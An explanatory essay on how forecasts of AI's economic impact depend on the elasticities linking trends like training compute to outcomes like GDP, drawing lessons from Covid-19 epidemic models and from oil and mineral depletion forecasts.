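# Choosing which quantity to extrapolate when forecasting the impact of advanced AI

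## From a rising trend to a forecast of impact

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence usually start from a measurable quantity that has grown steadily for years, such as the computation used to train a model, its scores on standard tests, the length of the tasks it can finish, or the revenue of the company that sells it. The forecaster extends the trend in this *extrapolated quantity* and then draws a conclusion about the *outcome* of interest, such as jobs or the size of the economy. That conclusion depends on an assumption about how much the outcome changes when the extrapolated quantity changes. If the assumption fails, the forecast of the outcome will be wrong even if the trend continues exactly as expected.

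Public disagreements about AI are often about this gap between trend and impact. In September 2025, Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, compared doubts about AI progress to the slow early reaction to Covid-19, as PPC Land reported in *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*. When the comparison came up again in February 2026, Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, agreed that AI was growing exponentially but expected its effects on daily life to arrive as "a series of S curves", with bottlenecks and time to adjust.

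### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every period of equal length. Its *doubling time* is how long it takes to double. With a starting value x₀ and a doubling time d, the value after a time t is

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/d)

A quantity that starts at 100 and doubles every four months reaches 200 after four months, 400 after eight, 800 after a year, 6,400 after two years and 51,200 after three. On a chart with an ordinary vertical axis, the first year looks almost flat. A logarithmic axis gives equal heights to equal ratios, so the step from 100 to 200 takes up as much room as the step from 25,600 to 51,200, and the series becomes a straight line. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time. The line is easy to extend, which is much of its appeal.

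### The chain from inputs to outcomes

Money buys chips, and chips perform the computation that trains a model. More computation and better algorithms raise the model's benchmark scores. A model with higher scores may succeed at more real work. Firms and households may then adopt it, which may change output and employment. A *link* is the relation that determines how a change in one of these quantities changes the next.

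| Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Investment | The money that companies spend on chips, data centres and research |
| Chip stock | The total computing capacity of the AI chips in operation |
| Training compute | The number of arithmetic operations that go into training one model |
| Effective compute | Training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms |
| Benchmark score | The share of a fixed set of test tasks that a model gets right |
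| Capability index | One score per model, a statistical estimate from many benchmarks; the research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) |
| Time horizon | The human completion time of tasks that an AI finishes with a given probability, usually 50 percent |
| Uplift | The change in people's productivity when they work with AI |
| Adoption | The share of firms or workers that use AI |
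| Revenue | What AI companies earn from sales |
| Output | The value of the goods and services that an economy produces, usually its GDP |
| Employment | The number of people in paid work |

The middle of this chain is hard to measure, and the choice of measure can change the shape of the trend. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares two popular charts of AI progress. Progress is close to a straight line when the ECI is plotted on a linear axis, but exponential when measured by time horizon. The essay treats the charts as essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis, so the claim that "AI is improving exponentially" depends partly on which measure is plotted.

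Two forecasters can also disagree because they are forecasting different stages of AI's impact. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate three stages: a capability exists, companies deploy it, and society measurably changes. On their account, a researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. They cite the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption, though they add that software spreads much faster than electric motors did. A 2023 survey of AI researchers shows a similar gap, with a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of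 the 69-year difference comes from the wording of the questions, but full automation also requires people to deploy the machines.

Many AI forecasts extend to *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution. This usage goes back to *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), which described a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition with several alternative tests, one of which is whether an AI can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and at about the cost of human workers. This test describes a capability, which an AI could have before it is adopted, while the broad definition describes an outcome. Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite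 likely meet the broad one, but said that neither strictly implies the other.

*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists the questions that transformative AI raises for economists. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the paper sets the threshold for transformative AI at growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital together) of at least three to five times the historical rate.

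In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a study of AI that speeds up AI research, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. In their model, narrow capabilities can accelerate while broad ones do not, for instance because data on ordinary work is scarce. A forecaster with good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research therefore still needs separate evidence about the rest of the economy.

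### Elasticity and the growth-rate formula

Economists measure the strength of a link by its *elasticity*: the percentage change in one quantity per one percent change in another, while everything else stays fixed. For an outcome y that depends on x,

ε = (dy/dx) · (x/y)

which is the slope of y against x when both axes are logarithmic. If x grows at the rate g_x and nothing else changes, y grows at the rate

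g_y = ε · g_x

The growth rates here are continuous. If x grows by a factor of 8 and the elasticity ε is constant, y grows by a factor of 8^ε. When y has several inputs, its growth rate is the sum of each input's elasticity times that input's growth rate. Estimating one input's elasticity by dividing y's growth rate by that input's growth rate therefore wrongly includes the contributions of the other inputs. For example, benchmark scores have risen along with training compute, but algorithms improved over the same years, so dividing the growth rate of scores by that of compute attributes the algorithms' contribution to compute.

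Suppose x doubles every four months, and so grows eightfold a year. If the elasticity of y with respect to x is 1, y also grows eightfold a year. If the elasticity is 0.3, y still grows exponentially, but only by a factor of about 1.87 a year, and takes more than thirteen months to double.

An elasticity that falls behaves differently, and Cunningham and colleagues give a case that is easy to work through. A computation has two necessary parts whose costs add, and AI helps to improve only one of them. Let both parts cost one unit at the start, and let x be the efficiency of the part that improves. The total cost falls from 2 to 1 + 1/x, so overall efficiency, relative to its starting value, is

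y = 2x / (1 + x)

and the elasticity of y with respect to x is 1/(1 + x). It begins at 0.5, drops to 0.11 after one year and to 0.015 after two. However good the first part gets, the second still costs one unit, and y can never do more than double.

| Time | x | y, elasticity 1 | y, elasticity 0.3 | y, falling elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 months | 4 | 4 | 1.52 | 1.60 |
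| 1 year | 8 | 8 | 1.87 | 1.78 |
| 2 years | 64 | 64 | 3.48 | 1.97 |
| 3 years | 512 | 512 | 6.50 | 2.00 |

The last two columns are nearly the same for the first year, and at eight months the one that is about to stall is ahead. With noisy data, nobody could tell them apart by fitting curves, but someone could do so by knowing that half the cost lay in a part that was not improving.

The elasticities along a path multiply. Four links with elasticities of 0.7 give an overall elasticity of 0.7⁴, or about 0.24, so an eightfold annual rise at the start of the path becomes a rise of about 65 percent at the end. If any link has an elasticity of zero, a rise at the start has no effect at the end. A link with an elasticity above 1 amplifies the rise, so a forecaster who assumes proportional effects will underestimate that link's effect.

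A percentage change in capability makes sense only on a scale with a real zero, and the ECI has none. Epoch AI first put the model GPT-5 at 2.7 and later, after resetting the scale, at 150. Cunningham and colleagues get around this by taking the exponential of the index. They then put the elasticity of capability with respect to training compute at about 6.5, a figure that would change with another choice of scale. The elasticity of economic output with respect to compute can still have a definite value, because a change of scale that raises the elasticity of capability with respect to compute lowers the elasticity of output with respect to capability by the same factor.

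Little is known about that value, mostly because of the last links. The data on inputs are decent. The same study reports that training compute has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010, and the stock of chips by a factor of 3.3 a year. It reports "little direct evidence" on the elasticity of GDP with respect to capability. It cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. At fourfold annual growth, training compute would multiply by 64 in three years. The survey makes proportionality look like a poor default, though it doesn't prove that the elasticity is near zero, since the effects may lag, as they did with electric motors.

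*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) offers a theoretical model of the last link, from AI productivity to GDP. In that model, over a middle range of AI productivity, the elasticity of GDP with respect to that productivity equals the AI sector's sales divided by GDP. If those sales came to 2 percent of GDP, a 1 percent gain in AI productivity would raise GDP by 0.02 percent. The ratio changes as the sector grows or its prices fall, so the elasticity is not constant even in this simple model.

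### How a link fails

*Adaptation* is a change in behaviour, prompted by the trend, that alters the outcome, as when people avoid crowds because infections are rising. *Substitution* is replacing a scarce input with another, usually because the first became more expensive, so a shortage of the input need not cause a shortage of the product. *Saturation* is the slowing of growth as a quantity nears a ceiling, such as 100 percent on a test. *Feedback* is an effect of a quantity's level on its own growth rate, as when AI models speed up the research that produces their successors.

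Adaptation and substitution mostly change ε in the formula, feedback changes g_x, and saturation can change either one. Any of them can make a forecast too high or too low, depending on what the forecaster assumed.

The familiar error in forecasting is to predict growth that is too fast. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus criticizes a projection that Anthropic would have $2 trillion in revenue in 2030, and calls this kind of reasoning the "trillion pound baby fallacy." A baby doubles its weight in its first four months, and if that trend continued, a seven-pound newborn would weigh more than a trillion pounds soon after its twelfth birthday.

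Some AI forecasts have also predicted progress that was too slow. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra compared the computation available for training AI with estimates of how much the human brain performs, and estimated a median date of around 2050 for transformative AI. Algorithms and computing power then improved faster than her model assumed, and Sarma and colleagues report that updated inputs move its central estimate to around 2030. Progress can also level off later than a forecaster expects. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes an analysis that projected AI progress would level off, shortly before the next model exceeded the projected curve.

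A less obvious way to underestimate the speed of AI's impact is to extrapolate only from what AI already does. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues that most future economic gains will come from tasks that current systems cannot do. Trends in present performance leave these tasks out. Two well-known academic estimates, Daron Acemoglu's 0.06 percent a year and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's 1 percent a year, effectively assume that AI gets no better, according to Cunningham (2025) in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*. Epoch AI's economic model, which lets capabilities grow, projects a world economy ten times larger by the time of full automation in 2034.

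Much of that enormous spread depends on how the elasticities change as AI improves. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* summarises work by the economist Ben Jones in which physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption limit the pace of innovation even when intelligence is unlimited. Other economists are less sure that such limits hold. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes one group of growth models in which the tasks that are hardest to improve hold back everything else, and a model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which growth can be explosive despite bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

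## Adaptation in epidemic forecasts

Epidemics are good for studying adaptation because the basic model is simple, growth is exponential at first, and the Covid-19 pandemic left a large record of forecasts to compare with what happened. When people stay home because others are dying, they change the death toll and also slow the spread of the virus, which is the trend the forecaster was extrapolating.

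### The SIR model

Most epidemic models descend from one that Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927. It splits a population into the susceptible, who can still catch the disease, the infected, who can pass it on, and the recovered, who no longer can. If s, i and r are the shares of the population in each group, then

ds/dt = −β·s·i

di/dt = β·s·i − γ·i

dr/dt = γ·i

Here β is the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible, and γ is the rate of recovery, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. The ratio R₀ = β/γ is the *basic reproduction number*, the number of people one case infects at the start of the epidemic.

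At that point s is almost 1, and the second equation reduces to di/dt = (β − γ)·i. Infections therefore grow exponentially, with a doubling time of ln 2/(β − γ). If R₀ is 2.4 and an infection lasts five days, infections double every two and a half days.

Growth ends in this model because the virus runs out of people. Infections peak when s has fallen to 1/R₀, which for an R₀ of 2.4 means that 58 percent of the population has caught the disease. This is the threshold of *herd immunity*. The epidemic then overshoots it, because about 22 percent of the population is infected at the peak and still passing the virus on. To find where it stops, divide the first equation by the third, which gives ds/dr = −R₀·s and therefore s = e^(−R₀·r). At the end nobody is infected, so if z is the share who ever caught the disease, r = z and s = 1 − z:

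1 − z = e^(−R₀·z)

For an R₀ of 2.4, the solution is z ≈ 0.88. It depends only on R₀, not on how fast the epidemic spreads. Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) used the same R₀ in a far more detailed simulation with households, schools and workplaces, and got 81 percent (*Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*).

### When contacts fall as deaths rise

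All of this assumes that β is constant, so that people go on meeting each other at the usual rate while the hospitals fill. In May 2020 the economist Cochrane, in *An SIR model with behavior* (2020), replaced the constant with a reaction. If δ is the number of deaths per day per million people,

β = β₀·e^(−α·δ)

where α is the strength of the reaction, whether it comes from private caution or from government orders. Cochrane set α so that 50 daily deaths per million would cut contacts by nine-tenths, which makes it about 0.046.

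Now follow the *effective reproduction number* R, the number of people that one case infects under current conditions. While R is above 1, infections rise, deaths follow, people cut their contacts and R falls. Once R is below 1, deaths decline, people relax and R climbs again. The only resting point is R = 1. As long as nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of deaths at that point is

δ* = ln(R₀)/α

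With Cochrane's starting R₀ of 5, this comes to 35 deaths per million per day. A reaction five times as strong, which he also tried, lowers it to 7, or about 2,300 a day in a country the size of the United States. R is 1 in both cases, so deaths still plateau in a more cautious country, but at a lower level. Because the plateau depends on the logarithm of R₀, it is also fairly insensitive to how contagious the virus is. Doubling R₀ from 2.4 to 4.8 makes early growth 2.7 times as fast but raises the plateau by only 79 percent.

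When daily deaths plateau, cumulative deaths rise in a straight line. In *The Impact of Vaccines and Behavior on US Cumulative Deaths from COVID-19*, Atkeson and Kissler (2024) point out that cumulative deaths in the United States grew about linearly from very early on, with no long exponential phase. They call this one of the most remarkable features of the pandemic.

Epidemic waves come from delays in people's reactions. In Cochrane's first model, people react to the number of infections, and the epidemic rises to a plateau and stays there. In his second, they react to deaths, which trail infections by weeks. By the time deaths are high enough to frighten people, infections have already risen too far, so people cut back sharply on contact. They relax when deaths fall, and a second, smaller wave begins. Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the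 shape of epidemics away from peaks*, get the same result from a different reaction formula, and the waves in their model grow larger as the hospital stay before death increases from 7 days to 28. A recent model of New York City's epidemic, *Bayesian calibration of adaptive-behavior SIR models for multi-wave COVID-19 incidence* (2026), includes the delay as a separate parameter. The paper cautions that its fitted transmission rates are not purely biological quantities, which is true of any transmission rate (β) estimated while people are changing their behavior in response to the epidemic.

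The first phase of the pandemic fits this account well. Atkeson, Kopecky and Zha studied 69 countries and 34 US states in *Behavior and the Transmission of COVID-19*. In the median region, daily deaths were growing by about 12 percent a day when cumulative deaths reached 25. Within 30 days the growth rate had fallen to zero, and it stayed fairly close to zero until the data ended in November 2020. Very few of these places could have been near herd immunity. Blood tests indicated that 11.5 percent of people in the United States had been infected by December 2020.

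After the first phase the fit gets worse. Atkeson and colleagues found that the tight relation between daily deaths and transmission disappeared after the early months, in California and everywhere else they looked. Weitz and colleagues compared deaths with phone-location data in 17 states and found that in most of them people started moving around more *before* deaths had peaked, which the simple model rules out. Weitz and colleagues add fatigue to the model, as does Atkeson's later work. In the model of Atkeson and Kissler, the strength of the reaction drops in November 2020 to 35 percent of its earlier value, which by the formula above would raise the plateau almost threefold. *A Parsimonious Behavioral SEIR Model of the 2020 COVID Epidemic* (Atkeson 2021) attributes most of the surge in American and British deaths at the end of 2020 to fatigue rather than the new variant of the virus.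 This may well be right, but the size and date of the drop were chosen to match waves that had already happened, so nobody could have put them into a forecast in April 2020.

### What adaptation changed and what it only delayed

Adaptation changed the peak and length of the epidemic much more than the total number of deaths. Atkeson (2021), in *Behavior and the Dynamics of Epidemics*, ran one model of the US epidemic with and without people's reaction to deaths, leaving vaccines out of both runs. Without the reaction, deaths peaked at over 30,000 a day, at least ten times the true figure, and the epidemic ended within six to nine months instead of two and a half years. Including the reaction only lowered total deaths from 1.5 million to 1.27 million, because the reaction fades as deaths fall and the virus keeps coming back until enough people are immune.

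*Virus Dynamics with Behavioral Responses*, a theoretical paper from 2020, seems to contradict this, since behaviour substantially reduces the share of people eventually infected in its model. Both results are possible under the SIR equations. With an R₀ of 2.4, the plain model ends with 88 percent of people having been infected, while the herd immunity threshold is 58 percent. A behavioural response that fades with the disease can prevent some or all of the infections above that threshold, but it can't stop the epidemic for good below it. That takes a permanent change in behaviour or a vaccine.

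People's caution delayed infections, and the arrival of vaccines made that delay far more valuable. In the model of Atkeson and Kissler, 1.18 million Americans die by February 2024, close to the real number. Without vaccines, the total is 1.98 million. With vaccines but without the caution, it is 3.35 million, because most people catch the virus in 2020, before there is a vaccine and when an infection is most dangerous. So a forecaster in March 2020 who knew exactly how people would behave would still have needed to know when vaccines would arrive. An influential 2006 study of pandemic flu had concluded that vaccination would do almost nothing if it began more than 120 days after the first case, because it assumed that nobody could hold off an epidemic for longer than that.

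### Report 9

The best-known forecast of the pandemic is Report 9, by Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London. Published on 16 March 2020, it estimated 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. These figures are a *conditional forecast*, a statement of what happens if a named assumption holds. The assumption, which Report 9 called "unlikely", was that there would be no control measures and no spontaneous change in behaviour.

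Most of the report is about what would happen if people did respond. In one set of scenarios, called mitigation, home isolation, household quarantine and distancing by the elderly slow the epidemic for about three months. In another set, distancing, and in some versions school closures, start when weekly intensive-care cases pass a threshold and stop when cases fall. The simulated epidemic then comes in waves for two years, and in the example the report plots, restrictions are in force about two-thirds of the time.

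| | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reacts | 510,000 | 2.2 million |
| Best mitigation scenario | about 250,000 | 1.1 to 1.2 million |
| On-off restrictions over two years, R₀ of 2.4 | 8,700 to 98,000 | no separate figures |
| What happened | over 200,000 by mid-2022 (UK death certificates) | 1.13 million by June 2023 |

The American death count comes from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), as Atkeson notes in *The Impact of Vaccines and Behavior on U.S. Cumulative Deaths from COVID-19* (2023). Deaths in both countries eventually reached about half of the headline number or slightly less, but much more slowly. The unmitigated epidemic would have been largely over within 2020, but by the end of that year close to 390,000 Americans had died, less than a fifth of 2.2 million. The final US toll is almost exactly that of the mitigation scenario, though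 this is mostly a coincidence, since that scenario had a single short epidemic and no vaccine. British deaths were well above those in the on-off scenarios, which assumed the government would respond to every rise in intensive-care cases for two years.

Many people nonetheless read the 2.2 million as a prediction, and some then mocked it for ignoring human behaviour. The economist Timothy Taylor replies in *Revisiting March 2020*, a post on his blog Conversable Economist, that these critics can't have looked at the report. He also notes that many people who rejected the height of the curve accepted its shape, a single hump that would be gone by summer. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, compared the pandemic to a snowstorm, and Congress designed its first relief bills to last a couple of months. But the short hump depends on the same assumption as the high death toll,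 that people don't change their behaviour. If they do, the peak is lower and the epidemic lasts longer, coming in waves that the report had charted.

The forecast probably also helped make its own assumption false. On 11 March, President Trump had told Americans that the risk was very low for the vast majority of them. On the day Report 9 came out, his administration told them to avoid gatherings of more than ten people. The epidemiologist Eleanor Murray, whom Conversable Economist quotes, thinks the number "rightly spurred both governments and individuals to action." A forecast that fails because people act on it is *self-defeating*, and it would be a mistake to count its failure against the forecaster. Quanta Magazine's *The Hard Lessons of Modeling the Coronavirus Pandemic* notes that weather is different, because fleeing a hurricane doesn't change its path.

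This does make a conditional forecast hard to check, because every country reacted. Later models that assumed no reaction gave figures on either side of the 2.2 million forecast, so it looks reasonable as an estimate for that scenario. Atkeson got 1.5 million American deaths using a lower fatality rate, while Atkeson and Kissler got 3.35 million over four years with new variants and fading immunity. Atkeson and Kissler add that the scenario is artificial, because more than 60,000 people die every day at the peak of their own unmitigated run, and people would surely have stayed home by then whatever the government did.

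Wrong assumptions about behaviour can also make a forecast too low. In the autumn of 2020 the University of Illinois reopened its campus, relying on a model that allowed for parties, imperfect testing and students without symptoms. A week into term nearly 800 students had tested positive, more than the model had projected by Thanksgiving. Quanta Magazine reports that some students had gone to parties after testing positive and being told to quarantine, which the modellers hadn't anticipated.

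### How the forecasting hubs scored

Forecasts a few weeks ahead are easier to grade, and during the pandemic there were millions of them. From April 2020, the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst ran the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly predictions from dozens of teams and combined them into an average forecast, or *ensemble*. The organisers compared all the forecasts with a deliberately naive baseline that predicts no change. According to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, the baseline takes the latest observed number as its forecast and adds a range based on past weekly changes.

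Many teams could not beat the baseline at predicting cases. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer et al., 2024) scored 9.7 million forecasts of one to four weeks ahead. Seven of 22 teams beat the baseline for states, and 11 beat it for the country as a whole. The abstract says that most forecasts beat the baseline, which is hard to reconcile with those counts. The ensemble beat it too, but even its forecasts failed when they mattered most. Its 95 percent prediction intervals should have contained the true number 95 percent of the time, but they did so less than 50 percent of the time while the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves were growing. In September 2021 the hub removed case forecasts beyond one week from its main ensemble, and in December the CDC stopped posting case forecasts altogether.

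Deaths were easier to forecast than cases. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, found that the hub's ensemble was more accurate than every model that went into it. In a similar project, *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, some models beat a forecast of no change for deaths up to four weeks ahead, but for cases only over shorter periods. The follow-up study, *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, gives the likely reason. People who will die in three weeks have mostly caught the virus already, so forecasters can use cases and hospital admissions to predict deaths. They had no comparable early indicator for cases, and mostly extended the trend.

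Extending the trend works badly at a turning point, and the behavioural model explains why turning points were so common. The growth rate of infections is γ·(R − 1), and people's reactions keep pushing R towards 1, where growth changes sign. For an infection that lasts five days, cases grow by 75 percent in four weeks if R is 1.1 and fall by 43 percent if R is 0.9. A difference of less than a fifth in how often people meet therefore changes the case count after four weeks by a factor of three. Early in the epidemic, when R was 2.4, a forecaster who made the same error in R would still have predicted the direction correctly.

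Few modelling teams tried to anticipate such changes. Of the models that Lopez and colleagues examined, 3 of the 26 for cases and 7 of the 28 for deaths assumed that social distancing or other behaviour would change during the forecast period. The hub had asked for unconditional forecasts, which allow for every possible change in policy and behaviour, but according to Cramer and colleagues most teams supplied conditional ones. Assuming some adaptation did not guarantee accuracy, since only one of the three case models that did so beat the baseline both for states and nationally. But two detailed simulations did predict a downturn in Polish cases in early 2021, and both teams had drawn heavily on the effects of earlier restrictions there.

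### Covid as an analogy for AI

Schrittwieser compared AI to the first weeks of the Covid pandemic. He argued that anyone who extrapolated the exponential then could see what was coming, long before most politicians and commentators stopped treating it as a remote possibility. The obvious objection is that Covid did not keep growing.

He is right about the first weeks. The SIR equations predict exponential growth before anyone reacts, and in February 2020 extending the case counts by a few weeks was a far better guide than official reassurance. Some experts did more or less that. In January the modeller Joseph Wu and his colleagues in Hong Kong inferred from travel volumes and a handful of cases abroad that Wuhan's outbreak had to be much larger than reported. In February Lauren Ancel Meyers, a mathematical biologist at the University of Texas, told the CDC and others how much the virus was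 spreading before symptoms appeared. She told Quanta Magazine that the response was that she must be wrong.

The reply is right about the longer run. Daily deaths in the median region were growing by 12 percent a day at the start. At that rate, a cumulative toll of 25 would pass the population of the United States in less than five months. The actual growth rate fell to zero within a month. But more than a million Americans died, so the end of exponential growth did not vindicate the people who had dismissed it.

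Neither side can use the Covid case to predict when AI progress might slow. Changes in people's behavior slowed Covid strongly, but even specialists found the timing hard to predict. New Yorkers reacted late despite the warning from Italy, and Atkeson and Kissler say it is unclear what reaction to expect in the next epidemic.

Epidemics and AI also differ in what adaptation changes. In an epidemic, the people who change their behaviour are the ones who spread the virus, so their caution slows the growth of infections, which is the quantity being extrapolated. The share of Covid-19 infections that were fatal was comparatively stable, at about 1 percent in 2020 and somewhat less the next year. With AI, adaptation could easily alter the technology's effects and leave its growth unchanged. An office worker who retrains, or a firm that reorganises around a new model, changes what AI does to jobs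 and output without slowing the training of the next model. A closer parallel to people avoiding each other would be investors withdrawing their money, or governments limiting how much computation companies may use.

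## Substitution in resource-depletion forecasts

When a raw material runs short, people react to its price, often without knowing that there is a shortage, whereas in an epidemic they react to deaths. Most forecasts that the world would run out of oil, metals or food underestimated the reaction to price. This reaction is much less dependable for things nobody pays for, such as the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon dioxide.

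### The exponential reserve index

The simplest way to forecast when a resource will run out is to divide the amount left by the amount used each year. Around 1970, the world's known oil reserves were 455 billion barrels, enough for 31 years at the current rate of use. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows et al., 1972), a report for the Club of Rome, pointed out that oil consumption was growing by 3.9 percent a year, so the reserves would run out sooner.

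To find out how much sooner, suppose that use starts at u₀ a year and grows at a continuous rate r. Total use after T years is then u₀·(e^(rT) − 1)/r. If the reserves would last s years at constant use, they amount to u₀·s. Setting the two equal and solving for T gives what Meadows and colleagues called the *exponential reserve index*:

T = ln(rs + 1)/r

For oil, rs is 0.039 × 31, or 1.209. Adding 1 and taking the natural logarithm gives 0.793, and dividing that by 0.039 gives 20.3 years. With five times the reserves, s is 155 and the result is 50.1 years. The book lists 20 and 50 years.

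| Resource | Years left at constant use | Growth of use per year | Years left if growth continues | The same, with five times the reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 4.1% | 9 | 29 |
| Oil | 31 | 3.9% | 20 | 50 |
| Copper | 36 | 4.6% | 21 | 48 |
| Natural gas | 38 | 4.7% | 22 | 49 |
| Chromium | 420 | 2.6% | 95 | 154 |
| Coal | 2,300 | 4.1% | 111 | 150 |

All the figures in this table come from the book and agree with the formula, but a few of the book's other entries do not. For mercury, the book lists 13 years at both constant and growing use, which is impossible. The formula gives 11 years at growing use.

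In the coal row, growth cuts 2,300 years to 111, which shows why the index made such an impression. Once rs is large, doubling the reserves adds only about as many years as consumption takes to double, which is 18 for oil. Meadows and colleagues concluded that the exact size of the earth's limits hardly mattered. But how long reserves last is very sensitive to r. If oil use grew by 1 percent a year instead of 3.9, the fivefold reserves would last 94 years. If it shrank by more than 1/s a year, here about 0.65 percent, the reserves would never run out, because total future use would be less than the reserves.

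### Why reserves grow

Reserves include only the oil in the ground that companies have found and can extract at a profit with current prices and technology. Companies have little reason to pay now to find oil that they will sell in forty years, so the index may be low only because they haven't yet looked for more. When the price rises, deposits that were too deep or too poor become worth extracting and companies explore for more, which raises s in the formula. Users also waste less oil and some switch to alternatives, which lowers r.

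After the price shocks of the 1970s, growth in oil consumption fell to less than 2 percent a year, partly because many power stations switched to other fuels. Known reserves also grew. The world has burned more than a trillion barrels since 1970, over twice the reserves known at the time, but BP still put proved reserves at about 1.7 trillion barrels at the end of 2020. By then, even the depletion dates in the fivefold column had passed for gold, copper, natural gas and oil, and companies were still producing all of them.

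Meadows and colleagues knew the index was crude. They also modelled a resource like chromium, with enough reserves to last 400 years at constant use. The model included prices, better mining technology and substitutes. At first, technology keeps the price low while use grows exponentially. Then costs rise faster than technology can reduce them, and buyers economise and switch to other metals. After 125 years, about 5 percent of the chromium is left, at a price almost nobody will pay, and doubling the reserves delays this by only 20 years.

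*The Limits to Growth* did consider prices. Its weakness is that the model assumes a fixed stock of resources, and depletion eventually outweighs improvements in technology. The book also predicted that most of the important nonrenewable resources would be extremely costly in a hundred years, even under the most optimistic assumptions about substitution, "as long as the demand for resources continues to grow exponentially." But substitution is one of the main reasons that demand for any single material stops growing.

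### Hubbert's peak

The most successful depletion forecast made a similar assumption. In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geophysicist at Shell, predicted when American oil production would peak. He reasoned that production must start and end at zero, and that the area under the production curve must equal all the oil that would ever be recovered. Production would peak in about 1965 if that total was 150 billion barrels, or in about 1970 if it was 200 billion.

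American oil production peaked in 1970 at 9.6 million barrels a day and had fallen to about 5 million by 2008. Hubbert's forecast looked right for nearly four decades, and others applied his method to the whole world.

U.S. drillers combined horizontal wells with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks the rock with high-pressure fluid, and began to extract oil from shale. Geologists had long known that the oil was there, and high prices in the 2000s made it profitable to extract. U.S. production passed its 1970 record in 2018 and exceeded 13 million barrels a day in 2024. By then the country had produced well over 200 billion barrels in total.

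Hubbert's total was a good estimate of the oil recoverable with methods much like those of 1956, and his date held while methods stayed similar. His world forecast went wrong earlier. He expected production to peak around 2000 at about 12.5 billion barrels a year, but actual production that year was about twice as high and still rising.

The price of oil was no easier to predict. In 2005 the banker Matthew Simmons bet the journalist John Tierney that oil would average at least $200 a barrel in 2010, in 2005 dollars. It averaged $71, and Simmons's side lost. But in 2000 the economist Zagros Madjd-Sadjadi had bet that the price would fall to $25 by 2010, after adjusting for inflation, and he lost too.

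### Scenarios or predictions?

People often cite *The Limits to Growth* as a failed prophecy. Resilience's *Revisiting The Limits to Growth*, a defence of the book, quotes a Foreign Affairs article claiming that the Club of Rome wrote that only 550 billion barrels of oil remained and would run out by 1990. *The Club of Rome's New Malthusianism-Lite Report*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, similarly claims that oil, gas, copper, tin and lead were predicted to run out by 2000.

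These dates come from the column of the book's table that assumes no new discoveries and unchanged growth. The next column had oil running out around 2020, and Meadows and colleagues added that real availability would depend on much more complicated factors. The figures were conditional forecasts, like the 2.2 million American deaths in Report 9, but the critics cited them without their assumptions.

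That defence doesn't cover the book's main argument, which rests on a computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution. In the "standard run", which continues the policies of the time, shrinking resources stop industrial growth, and population then falls because more people die. Meadows and colleagues also ran the model with other assumptions, some of which avoid the collapse. But Reason quotes them as calling "exponential growth of population and capital, followed by collapse" the basic behaviour of the world system. Readers were entitled to take this as a claim about where the world was heading unless it changed course.

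In 2008 Graham Turner compared the runs with three decades of statistics and found that the data were close to the standard run. Gaya Herrington updated the comparison in 2020. *Watching Population Bomb*, a post on Do the Math, a physicist's blog, cites her work as evidence that the world is closest to a run with twice the original resources. The post also notes that the book's forecast of a population peak around the middle of this century can't yet be called wrong.

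Herrington found that a second run, in which technology improves quickly, fitted the data about as well as the run that ends in collapse. The second run ends in a moderate decline, so the good fit is only limited evidence for a collapse. The runs differ little until about 2020, so a good fit up to then mostly confirms that population and industry kept growing, which nearly every forecaster expected.

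The population forecast could also come true for the wrong reason. In the standard run, hunger and poor medical care stop population growth by raising the death rate. In reality, growth has slowed because people are having fewer children. According to Do the Math, annual growth fell from 1.8 percent in the late 1980s to about 0.85 percent recently. Reason reports that a newer study for the Club of Rome projects that population will peak in the 2050s at 8.5 to 8.8 billion, with no global food shortage. A chart of population alone might look much the same whether growth stopped because of a catastrophe or because people had fewer children.

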